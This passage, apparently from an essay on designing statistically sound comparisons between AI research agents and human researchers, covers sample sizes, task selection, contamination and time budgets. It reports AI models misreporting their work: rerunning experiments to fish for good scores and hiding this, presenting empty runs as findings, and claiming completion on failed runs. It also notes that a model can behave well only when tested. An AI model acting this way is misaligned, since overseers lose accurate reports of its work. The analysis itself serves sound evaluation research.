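| Researcher skill | 0.04 ÷ 3 | 0.0133 | 46% |
| Change in the gap between tasks | 0.09 ÷ 8 | 0.0113 | 39% |
| Researcher-by-task variation and noise | 0.09 ÷ 24 | 0.0038 | 13% |
| Agent runs | 0.04 ÷ 48 | 0.0008 | 3% |
| Total | | 0.0292 | |

The standard error is √0.0292, or 0.17, so the 95% interval extends about 0.33 on either side of the estimate. If the agent leads by 0.30, the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.63, so the laboratory can't rule out that researchers are just as good.

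Adding agent runs costs the least, but a hundred times as many would lower the standard error only from 0.171 to 0.168. Using 80 tasks instead of eight would lower it to 0.12, but even infinitely many tasks would leave it at 0.115, because the three researchers may all happen to be strong or weak, and their skill carries over from task to task. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, since the laboratory has to estimate the spread in skill from the same three people. The usual multiplier of 1.96 for a 95% interval assumes that the spread is known. With three researchers and no other source of variation, the correct multiplier is 4.3.

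Radiology studies often use only slightly more readers than this minimum. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* (Dendumrongsup, Plumb and colleagues, 2014) found a median of six readers per study. With six researchers, the standard error in the example would fall from 0.17 to 0.14.

A comparison can be much more precise when the agent and the researchers do the same tasks. If task difficulty has a standard deviation of 0.4 and the agent gets a different set of eight tasks from the researchers, the standard error rises from 0.17 to 0.26.

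Anthropic's study had two researchers, one problem and a team of agents that is best counted as one run. With the invented figures, that design has a standard error of 0.44, so even a gap of 0.74 would not be statistically significant. The real variation may be much smaller. But one problem is not enough to estimate how much the gap varies between problems, which is the largest source of error in the invented figures.

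### One task per researcher

Three researchers doing eight tasks each is 24 attempts. A laboratory can get the same number by recruiting 24 researchers and giving each of them one task, with three people on each of the eight tasks. This is a nested design. The variance becomes

σ²_R/24 + σ²_D/8 + σ²_E/24 + σ²_run/48

and the standard error falls to 0.13, for the same amount of human work. A lead of 0.30 would now have an interval from 0.04 to 0.56.

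| Design, with six agent runs per task | Human attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 researchers, all doing the same 8 tasks | 24 | 0.17 |
| 3 researchers, all doing the same 80 tasks | 240 | 0.12 |
| 24 researchers, 3 on each of 8 tasks | 24 | 0.13 |
| 24 researchers, all doing the same 8 tasks | 192 | 0.12 |
| 24 researchers, 1 on each of 24 tasks | 24 | 0.10 |

Having all 24 researchers do all eight tasks takes eight times as much work as the nested design and barely improves on it, because the main limit is then the number of tasks. Spreading the nested design's 24 attempts over 24 tasks is better, if the laboratory can build that many.

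Radiologists have found the same thing in practice. In the VIPER study, 20 radiologists worked in four groups of five, and each group read mammograms from a different set of women. For the part of the study with the fewest cancers, Gallas reports a standard error for the AUC of 0.023 from 3,480 readings, compared with 0.041 from 8,700 readings for a fully crossed design. Another reading of the same mammogram adds less precision than a reading of a new one. Each radiologist in the crossed design reads more cancers, 30 against 20, but all of them read the same 30, while the four groups cover 80 between them.

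Nesting makes some explanations impossible to tell apart. If Ana does only Task 1 and scores well, she may be an excellent researcher, Task 1 may have suited her, or she may have been lucky. In a crossed study, the investigators could look at her other seven tasks. In a nested study, they see only how much people on the same task differ, which combines skill with everything in E. In the example, this combined standard deviation is 0.36.

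The average gap doesn't depend on how that 0.36 is divided, and the nested design has a standard error of 0.13 either way. But someone planning a crossed study with three researchers and eight tasks can't work out its standard error from the data. It would be anywhere from 0.13, if the differences are all luck and fit, to 0.24, if they are all lasting skill.

Results for single tasks are also harder to interpret when each researcher does only one. If the agent does unusually well against the researchers on Task 5, the task may suit agents, or the three researchers assigned to it may have been the weakest. Random assignment makes large imbalances less likely, but laboratories tend to match people to tasks in their own field, for good reasons. They can recover some of the lost information by giving each researcher two tasks, so that some tasks share researchers.

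Even a crossed study leaves skill at a particular task mixed with plain luck, since no researcher can attempt the same task afresh.

### TasteVal

The most thorough nested comparison so far is TasteVal, which Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn published in October 2026. It measures how well someone who is given a problem chooses experiments and draws conclusions from the results, which is part of what researchers call research taste. It doesn't test whether they can pick a problem worth solving.

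Jaffe and Sherburn divide the work between a Researcher and a Coder to separate taste from programming skill. The Researcher, who is the person or model being tested, describes an experiment in words. The Coder then writes the code, runs it and reports what happened. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8 and is not told whether the Researcher is human. The Coder may not suggest experiments or interpret the results, and the Researcher may not write code. Two other models check the messages in each direction, for example by rejecting a description so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions.

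This arrangement could lower the results of a model that reasons better when it works directly on the code. Jaffe and Sherburn checked this by having Opus 4.8 do both jobs, and its results were about the same.

The eight tasks cover work such as selecting training data, training language models and defending them against hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that future models can't learn them, but they do publish one task they didn't use. In it, the Researcher must choose 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about five billion in nine languages. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single H100, a processor widely used in AI, and up to 120 hours in all. Researchers can see their solutions' scores on a validation set, but the final score comes from a hidden test set.

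The human participants were 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. All had research experience directly related to their task, and Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field first. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Each made one attempt. At least two experts worked on every task, and the best attempt on each task became the baseline. Models made six attempts per task, and their results are averages.

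The experts may have needed more practice with the set-up. The checking model rejected about 5.6 of their experiments per attempt, compared with 0.5 for Claude Opus 5.5, mostly because the experts' descriptions left too much out. Rejections per proposed experiment were 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing than in the first ten, so the experts were still learning how to instruct the Coder. Rejected experiments used no computing time, and Jaffe and Sherburn don't consider the rejections clear evidence that the experts were at a disadvantage.

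The main measure is the compute multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn take the lower of the model's and the expert's final scores, then divide the computing time the expert needed to reach it by the time the model needed. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. They take the geometric mean of the multipliers over runs and then over tasks.

Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This figure covers only seven tasks because the model refused to do one. Its advantage in final scores was much smaller. It improved on the starting solution by 1.14 times as much as the best expert did, with an interval from 1.01 to 1.31. Opus 5.5 therefore reached a good solution far sooner than the experts, but its final solution was only slightly better. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had multipliers of 1.72 and 1.60, but both intervals included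 1.

The 2.30 is also an indirect measurement against people. Once a model passes the experts' best score, the basic comparison shows only how fast it reached that score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the result into human terms using other models that they can compare with both Opus 5.0 and the experts. The conversion rate varies up to ninefold between tasks.

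In ordinary research nobody supplies a scoring function. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the Researcher had no validation set and was shown neither its scores nor how the scoring worked. They tested Opus 5.0 and Opus 4.5 on these versions, but not Opus 5.5. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models nearly always built their own test sets. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it guessed was in the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

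With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts could also see their scores on these tasks, so the 0.54 compares a model without feedback to people who had it. Without feedback, the experts would presumably have done worse too, and Opus 5.0 might still be level with them. The result is a reason to doubt how far the 2.30 applies to messier research, but a fair test would need new human attempts without feedback.

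### What the TasteVal interval covers

Jaffe and Sherburn calculate their interval with a bootstrap. They draw tasks at random from their set, allowing repeats, then draw runs within each task the same way, and recompute the multiplier. They do this 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

They report that most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks, as the formula predicts for six runs per task. On a logarithmic scale, the interval for Opus 5.5 implies a standard error of about 0.34. If nearly all of this comes from differences between the seven tasks, the multiplier on a typical task differs from the average by a factor of about 2.5. Halving the standard error would take around 28 tasks, and running Opus 5.5 sixty times on each existing task would barely reduce it.

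An appendix explains that the bootstrap keeps the human baseline fixed instead of resampling the experts, so each task always has the same best human attempt. The interval still reflects some of the differences between experts, because different people did each task. Where the experts did worse than usual, the multiplier is higher, and this adds to the spread between tasks, which the bootstrap captures. The interval may therefore be roughly right for chance differences between groups of experts, although seven tasks is a small number to estimate it from.

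It can't show the effect of adding experts, which could only raise a best-attempt baseline. In the worked example, where people's scores on the same task have a standard deviation of 0.36, the best of three people would on average score about 0.31 above a typical researcher, and the best of six about 0.46. Adding tasks doesn't shrink the gap between the best of three and the best of six, because it affects every task in the same direction. For TasteVal, the lower end of the interval would reach 1 if better experts had needed 13% less computing time on every task. Jaffe and Sherburn have good evidence that Opus 5.5 beats the best of two or three specialists, and weaker evidence that it would beat the best of ten.

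The multiplier of 2.30 compares the model's average with the best human attempt, so it would almost certainly be higher against a typical expert.

Comparisons between models are safer because they all use the same human baseline. If that baseline is too low, every multiplier is too high by a similar proportion, and the trend hardly changes. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than the figure for any one model. They estimate that the multiplier of the best models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months).

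Leaving out one expert from each task and recomputing the baseline could show, using existing data, how much the choice of experts matters. If the 2.30 rose sharply with one fewer expert per task, it would probably fall with one more.

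## Choosing the research tasks

Adding tasks makes a comparison more precise only for tasks of the same kind. The formula for the standard error assumes a random sample of tasks, and few investigators draw one. They use tasks that they can score, that fit into a few days and that no model has seen before, but report the result as one about "AI research" in general.

The *population* of a study is all the tasks its result should apply to, weighted by how much each one matters. For a laboratory deciding whether to hire, the population might be every project its alignment team will start next year, weighted by hours of work.

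Suppose that 30% of this work has an automatic score, 50% needs an expert to judge it, and 20% can't go into a study at all, perhaps because it takes a year. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent leads researchers by 0.3 on the work with automatic scores and trails them by 0.1 on the work that experts judge. If g is the unknown gap on the rest, then

average gap = 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × g = 0.04 + 0.2g

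Since g could be anything from −1 to 1, the true average lies between −0.16 and 0.24. A study that used only tasks with automatic scores would report 0.3, which is outside this range. Testing a thousand such tasks instead of ten would make the investigators more confident in that estimate without correcting the error.

To draw a random sample of research tasks, investigators need a full list of them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has made a first attempt at such a list for frontier AI companies, with over sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing research, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing them, and communicating the findings. A laboratory could draw tasks from every category in proportion to the time its staff spend on each, and publish a count of the tasks it had to drop. Medical investigators often use a simpler safeguard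 and enrol consecutive patients. The equivalent would be to take the next twenty projects a team starts, including any dull ones.

### Spectrum bias

Diagnostic tests seem more accurate when they are tried on patients who are obviously ill. In *Spectrum Bias in the Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests* (1992), Lachs, Nachamkin and colleagues tried a urine dipstick on 366 patients with a suspected urinary tract infection. The dipstick detected 92% of infections among patients whom doctors already considered likely to be infected, but only 56% among the others, about whom doctors were less sure. A manufacturer that tested only the first group would overestimate how many infections the dipstick detects in the second. This error is called spectrum bias, and it comes from testing on an unrepresentative range of cases, usually with too many clear ones.

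Research tasks are easiest to judge when they can be scored automatically. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gave participants eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, so the script's running time could serve as the score. A score like this can't show whether a research programme was worth starting. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly argues that agents now make progress on AI research tasks where success is easy to verify, but that benchmarks cover little else.

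Testing on easily scored tasks probably biases the comparison toward the agent, even though easy scoring helps the human researchers too. Developers train models by trial and error, which requires a score, so they use tasks that can be scored automatically. Agents are therefore likely to have a larger lead on those tasks than on others.

An automatic score can also miss part of the job. METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet real problems from software projects, and 38% of its solutions passed tests written by the projects' maintainers. When METR's staff reviewed some of the work by hand, none of it was ready to merge into the project. The model is nearly two years old and the 38% is long out of date, but manually checking a few passing solutions is still an easy way to find out what the score misses.

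### Enrichment and the prevalence effect

About five in every thousand women who attend breast screening have cancer, so a study that needed 50 cancers would have to recruit around 10,000 women. Investigators usually add cancer cases instead, until these make up perhaps half the set. If the added cancers are typical, this needn't distort sensitivity or specificity, but it changes how often a positive reading is correct. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, a positive reading is correct 89% of the time when half the women have cancer, and 4% when five in a thousand do.

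Sets of research tasks tend to contain too many solvable problems, because their designers nearly always pick problems that have a solution, while most ideas that researchers try don't work. This makes overclaiming look less harmful than it is. Agents announced completion in about three quarters of the failed runs described earlier. If they also announce completion after every successful run, their announcements are right 57% of the time when half of all runs succeed, but only 13% of the time when one in ten does.

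Enrichment also changes how people behave. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months, so cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the women had cancer, and missed 12%. This tendency to miss more cases when they are rare is called the prevalence effect. It may be partly because people demand stronger evidence before they report something rare, which would fit the higher callback rates in VIPER's cancer-rich sets.

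A human researcher in a study knows that the investigators chose a task people can do, so they may persist after failures that would normally end the project. An agent may do the same if its prompt implies that a better method exists. Investigators could check for this by including a few tasks with no solution, such as a dataset with nothing to find, and crediting anyone who reports finding nothing.

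### The laboratory effect

*The "Laboratory" Effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) compared nine radiologists' decisions in the clinic with their decisions on the same mammograms in an experiment. The radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic and differed less from one another there. One plausible reason is that no patient's care depended on the experiment. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists detected more cancers in an experiment than in the clinic, but the two results are compatible. A radiologist can detect more cancers by calling back more women, including healthy ones, without performing better overall.

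If researchers' performance varies more in experiments than in their ordinary work, a pilot study used for planning will overstate how much they normally differ in skill.

Participants in a research experiment typically get working code, a fixed goal and a scorer that returns results within minutes. In normal research, the first outside opinion might be a review that arrives four months later. Fast, clear feedback probably favours agents, which can try hundreds of small variations without getting bored. Results from the TasteVal tasks without a scorer also suggest this, although there were only four such tasks.

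### Tasks that somebody has already solved

Choosing tasks by how the researcher or the agent performed on them can make one look better when the two are equally good. For example, a researcher and an agent might each attempt 100 tasks and solve half of them, with luck alone deciding which half. If the investigators keep only the 50 tasks that the researcher solved, the researcher scores 100% and the agent about 50%. If they keep only the 50 that the agent failed, the agent scores zero and the researcher about 50%.

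Both kinds of filtering are common. Tasks taken from published papers are mostly ones that worked for people, and benchmark designers who want difficult tasks are tempted to discard whatever current models can do. The remedy is to choose tasks using one set of attempts and measure performance using another. A different researcher of the same ability would solve about 25 of the 50 tasks that the first one solved, and so would the agent.

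Investigators can also select tasks by field. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports results on a benchmark of 206 tasks, made with help from fourteen specialist suppliers. The team chose fields where they expect advanced AI to have the most impact, including chip design, finance and alignment, and left out others, such as government and real estate. This selection is sensible for following the progress of the best models. But an average over those fields measures performance where people expect AI to be worth paying for, and a human team's strengths may lie elsewhere.

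### Contamination

An agent that has already seen a task or its answer may appear to discover a result that it is only recalling. The answer may be in its training data, in the files that the investigators supply, or online, where the agent can look it up during the run.

The easiest way to ensure that a model hasn't seen the answer is to use a result that came out after its cut-off date, the point at which its training data end. This works only until the next model arrives. It also doesn't keep the answer from human researchers, since specialists read the important papers in their field within weeks. The investigators can still compare an agent with the paper, but they will struggle to find qualified people who don't already know the answer.

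Questions with unpublished answers help ensure that neither the AI agents nor the human researchers already know the answers. The study of open-ended research described earlier relied on such questions. However, few are available, and each becomes unusable once someone publishes the answer.

Writing tasks from scratch avoids that deadline. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's work on how long a task AI can handle, used 66 new short tasks alongside two existing collections. Creating a research task takes a lot of work, because somebody has to design it, show that it can be solved and check that the scorer works. Task writers also tend to write tasks they know how to score, which brings back spectrum bias.

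Keeping a new task secret makes it useful for longer, and TasteVal relies on this. Outsiders can't judge whether a secret task is sound or resembles real research, but an independent reviewer could inspect it in confidence. If the model runs on its developer's servers, however, every run still sends the task to the developer.

Secret tasks also become less reliable with repeated use, even if nobody leaks them. Suppose a developer tests several versions of an agent on the same tasks and releases the one that scores highest. If the versions are equally good, and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten will score 3.1 points above its true level on average, and the best of a hundred will score 5.0 points above it. This can happen even if the developer sees only the total scores. The final comparison with researchers should therefore use tasks on which nobody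 has tested any version of the agent.

### A training method the models had not seen

Epoch AI relied on a cut-off date in InnovationEval, which tests whether an agent can carry out a whole project, from the first idea to the final analysis, and invent something as good as a recent human discovery. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first version, in which the human discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). SDPO is a post-training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Post-training improves a model after its initial training on large amounts of text.

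GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each received 3,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one AI processor) but no internet access, and had to beat a strong existing method. Neither came close to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. After Owen and Bye adjusted for training time and excluded improvements that broke the rules, the figure fell to 15%, and even that gain seemed to come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

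Both models' write-ups made their work look better than it was. When the models failed to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which would eventually produce a good score by chance. This is the best-of-many effect within a single project. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye don't claim to know how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

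By the time Epoch AI was ready to publish, developers had released two newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. The test could no longer show whether these models could come up with the idea, only whether they could use it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several bad results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three models matched the original result.

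Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out an idea is still a bottleneck, along with having it. That seems right for this problem, and it shows that investigators can learn from contaminated runs if they analyse them separately. They may need more than the final report to recognise contamination, though. Astra didn't mention SDPO when it presented its method, but it had searched the starting code for "SDPO" while it worked. A judge who saw only the write-up could have credited it with an independent discovery.

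The comparison with people is weaker. Epoch AI chose SDPO because it had worked. A capable researcher given the same code and 3,000 GPU-hours would probably also have fallen short of SDPO, perhaps by a long way. The 15% compares Sol with one successful paper, and doesn't show how Sol compares with a typical researcher. The study also used only one task, and a different discovery might have given a very different figure. Owen and Bye plan to repeat the test with other discoveries.

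### Work that researchers delegate

Investigators can study the work people already give to agents instead of building tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, takes this approach and is the source of the 46% success rate mentioned earlier. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

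These are real tasks, which is a big advantage over an invented set. But OpenAI's staff chose them one at a time, and they presumably know what agents are good at. The success rate can therefore rise because the agents improve or because people learn what to give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks when monitoring training runs and 25% when writing the software that runs finished models. If these were the only two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from a fifth of the total to a half, the overall rate would rise from 36% to 52% even if the agents didn't improve.

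The change in the mix of tasks could also have hidden some of the improvement. An earlier OpenAI report from September, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), described researchers handing over longer and higher-level tasks than before. OpenAI could separate the change in mix from the improvement by applying October's success rate for each kind of task to March's mix.

For the September report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify the outcomes and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so the sample probably over-represents work with a clear test of success. The November figures have the same weakness if they use the same method. OpenAI also noted in September that high-level planning made up very little of what agents wrote, so the sample includes hardly any work from Epoch AI's "deciding" category.

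The hours are estimates of human effort, whereas METR timed experts on the tasks in its 2025 paper. A researcher with four hours would also fail at some of these tasks, but nobody has measured how many, so there is no human success rate to compare with the 46%.

Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction, under supervision. Anthropic weights the tasks by human working time and includes work that nobody delegated, so its 26% is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 46%.

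### Work that a research group needs done

Epoch AI also tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, whether or not anyone would normally give them to an agent. The October version had 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of them.

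In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. With so few tasks, some of the 17-point difference may be luck, but it suggests that benchmark scores leave out something that matters at work. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

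An automatic scorer would have trouble catching many of the failures. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the empty runs as a key finding about the models. In November, models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the important results.

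A model that scores 82% is also further from the standard than the score suggests. If a piece of work has ten requirements and the model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time.

The study understates AI's abilities in one respect. Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task from the October set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. If tasks are removed once a model can do them, it's unsurprising that no model meets the standard on the rest. Replacing them with harder tasks may be difficult. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that abilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure.

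| Tasks | Who chose them | What they represent |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues' problem | Anthropic, because it has a single objective score | At most, alignment problems with such a score |
| InnovationEval | Epoch AI, because a recent paper had succeeded | Improvements to training that are known to be possible |
| GDPx | Kan and colleagues, with 14 suppliers | Fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most |
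| OpenAI's delegated tasks | OpenAI's research staff, one at a time | Work that staff think worth giving to an agent |
| Epoch AI's own work | Epoch AI | Regular work at one research group, minus at least one task that AI can do |

A laboratory that wants to know whether agents could take over its work would do best to follow Epoch AI's example and test them on its own work, including the tasks that agents can already do.

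### When the important questions have no score

Leaving out tasks that are hard to score is especially risky in alignment research, where they may be the most important ones. Weak-to-strong supervision can be scored only because the investigators already have the correct labels. Nobody will have those labels in the future situation that the problem represents, so the score measures success on a substitute problem. That success may not carry over to the real problem, and the method that brought no significant gain on a production model gives reason for doubt.

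Success in safety often means that something doesn't happen, which is slow to demonstrate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. Seeing no failures in 300 trials therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes around 30,000 trials without a failure. The trials must also resemble real use, and a model that can detect when it is being tested might behave well only during tests.

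When failures are rare, researchers can use enrichment. They deliberately train a flaw into a model, such as a hidden goal, and see who can find it. Because they know what they planted, they have a reference standard. But a planted flaw may be cruder than one that arises by accident, and the people or agents looking for it usually know that it's there. Spectrum bias and the prevalence effect would both raise detection rates, so an agent that finds nine out of ten planted flaws might find a much smaller share of natural ones.

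OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher. There is a good case for this, because much alignment work consists of training models, building tests and repairing broken experiments, and an agent that does these things well for one purpose can do them for another. It is harder to decide which dangers to study and to judge whether a reassuring result would still hold for a more capable model. Success on delegated engineering tasks is little evidence that an agent can do either. If agents mainly speed up work that can be scored, they may speed up capabilities research more than safety research.

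Investigators can estimate how much their study leaves out. Before considering how to score tasks, they can ask alignment researchers from several organisations to list the questions they most want answered, then count how many become study tasks. If only four out of forty do, an agent that outperforms the human researchers has shown its ability on a tenth of the list, and probably the tenth that is easiest to score.

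## Equal time, money, tools and number of attempts

After choosing the tasks, evaluators have to decide how much time, money and computing power each side gets, and how many attempts it can make. People and agents use resources so differently that making the comparison equal in one respect usually makes it unequal in another.

Suppose, for example, that the two researchers in Anthropic's study of weak-to-strong supervision worked eight hours a day and cost $150 an hour, the rate that Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid human researchers later in 2026 (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*).

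| | Two researchers | Nine agents |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 7 days | 5 days |
| Hours of work | 112 | 800 |
| Cost | $16,800, plus computing | $18,000, including computing |

The agents had less calendar time than the researchers and about the same money, but seven times as many hours of work. Whether the comparison seems fair could therefore depend on whether one looks at money or hours.

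### Choosing what to match

Calendar time matters most to a laboratory with a deadline. But matching only calendar time doesn't limit how many agents work at once, and agents can work around the clock.

Matching hours of work comes closer to comparing skill, but the same model gets more done in an hour on faster hardware.

Giving agents and humans the same amount of compute for experiments suits a laboratory that is short of processors. TasteVal did this, so neither side could win just by running more experiments. But matching compute alone doesn't limit how much either side thinks, so a person could spend a week planning each experiment and an agent could write hundreds of pages of reasoning.

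Total cost is the natural measure for a manager deciding what to buy, but it depends on which expenses are counted. Wen and colleagues report $22 per agent-hour, which includes training models. Chen and colleagues report about $4, which covers only the charge for running the agent. If a human researcher costs $150 an hour, the same money buys about 7 agent-hours at the first rate and 37 at the second.

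The budget should also include earlier work that the agents build on. Anthropic's agents started with code that two researchers had written in a week, so the 0.97 result took a week of human work plus five days of agent work. The agents could probably have rebuilt the four published methods in that code quickly, but a study that leaves this work out understates the effort behind their result.

Giving both sides identical tools can be unequal, because a tool that helps one side may be useless or harmful to the other. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested agents on research problems taken from five recent papers. When they gave an agent a tool to run several experiments in parallel, its average score fell from 0.39 to 0.13, on a scale where 1 matches the original paper. On one problem, the agent started three jobs, saw that their logs were empty, and cancelled all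 three after 52 minutes.

A good rule is to let each side use its usual tools, with time to practise, and to block only what gives away the answer. Garikaparthi and colleagues let their agents search the web and the scientific literature, but blocked 160 web addresses connected with the five papers used in the study. Whether the human researchers may use AI depends on whether the study is about people working without it or people as they now work.

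### Scores as curves

Investigators don't have to settle on one budget. They can record each side's score at many points and plot it against time or cost.

*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of 134 tasks from the Chinese company ByteDance, shows how to do this for agents. Each agent works for at least 12 hours. The testing software saves a copy of its work at fixed intervals and scores the copy on hidden cases, without showing the agent the result. The investigators therefore get a full curve without giving the agent any extra feedback. Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far closely follows

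S(t) = S_max ÷ [1 + (t_mid ÷ t)^β]

where t is the time spent, S_max is the ceiling that the score approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β is how sharply the score rises around that point. A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12 hours to within about one point out of 100. Single tasks are much less regular. Agents get stuck for hours and then make a sudden breakthrough, so a curve based on a handful of tasks is a poor guide to what would happen with more time.

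Two such curves can cross. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent has a ceiling of 60, reaches half of it in two hours and has a β of 1. A human researcher has a ceiling of 90, reaches half of it in 12 hours and has a β of 1.5.

| Time allowed | Agent | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 30 | 6 |
| 8 hours | 48 | 32 |
| 15 hours | 53 | 52 |
| 32 hours | 56 | 73 |

A study that stopped at eight hours would show that the agent was far better at projects of that length, but this would not be true of week-long projects.

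The curves also let us measure a lead as either the difference in score at a given time or the difference in time needed to reach a given score. When both curves are nearly flat, a small difference in score can correspond to a large difference in time. That is how Claude Opus 5.5 could be far ahead of TasteVal's experts on time but only slightly ahead on score.

*EdgeBench* has no performance curves for humans, only estimates of how long experts would need for its tasks, which average 57 hours. Adding human participants would be expensive mainly because of their wages, since saving and scoring copies of their work is no harder than for an agent.

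### A ranking that reversed

RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering problems that METR released in 2024, is the best-known example of the lead changing with the time budget. With two hours, the best AI systems scored four times as high as human experts, according to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), a chapter of its annual AI Index. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the AI systems.

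Agents have since become much better at these problems. In November 2025, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still put that model's overall RE-Bench score well below the alert threshold in the company's safety rules. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, which uses METR's records, gives a success rate of 1% for OpenAI's o1-preview from 2024, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. The lab doesn't define success or say how long people would need to achieve it, so these figures don't show whether Opus 4.6 would beat experts who had 32 hours.

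A 32-hour budget can mean one long attempt or the best of four eight-hour attempts, and which is better depends on the agent. In the *EdgeBench* tests, mostly of 2026 models, one continuous run did better than several independent ones. Garikaparthi and colleagues found that an agent using the older GPT-5 stopped improving after about nine hours. When they gave its best run on each problem another 12 hours and $10, the agent used them mostly on retries, and it would have done better to start again. Investigators can run a pilot to find out how each side best uses its time, then fix the arrangement before the real test.

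### The best of several attempts

If a researcher makes one attempt and an agent makes nine, and only the best of the nine counts, the agent will probably win even if the two are equally good. This advantage is easy to calculate when scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

With two attempts, X and Y, the better score is

(X + Y)/2 + |X − Y|/2

The first term averages μ. The difference X − Y has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, or 1.41σ. The average absolute value of a normal variable centred on zero is 0.80 times its standard deviation, so the second term averages ½ × 0.80 × 1.41σ = 0.56σ.

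For n attempts, the chance that every score is below some value is the chance for one score raised to the power n. This gives

expected best score = μ + σ × n ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(n−1) dz

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z.

| Attempts | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
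| 9 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 2.0 |
| 150 | 2.6 |

In the earlier worked example, an agent's scores on the same task had a standard deviation of 0.2. Its best run out of nine would score 0.30 above its average, which is as large as the lead the laboratory was trying to detect.

The advantage grows slowly, though. Going from nine attempts to 150 adds only 1.1 standard deviations, so a very large lead is hard to explain by the number of attempts alone.

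ResearchGym shows how much the number of attempts can affect an agent's score. Garikaparthi and colleagues took five papers that had won special recognition at conferences in 2025, removed each paper's new method from its code, and asked an agent using GPT-5 to beat the older methods that remained. The agent had three runs at each problem, with 12 hours and $10 per run. Its score averaged 0.39 across all runs, and 0.76 when counting only the best run on each problem.

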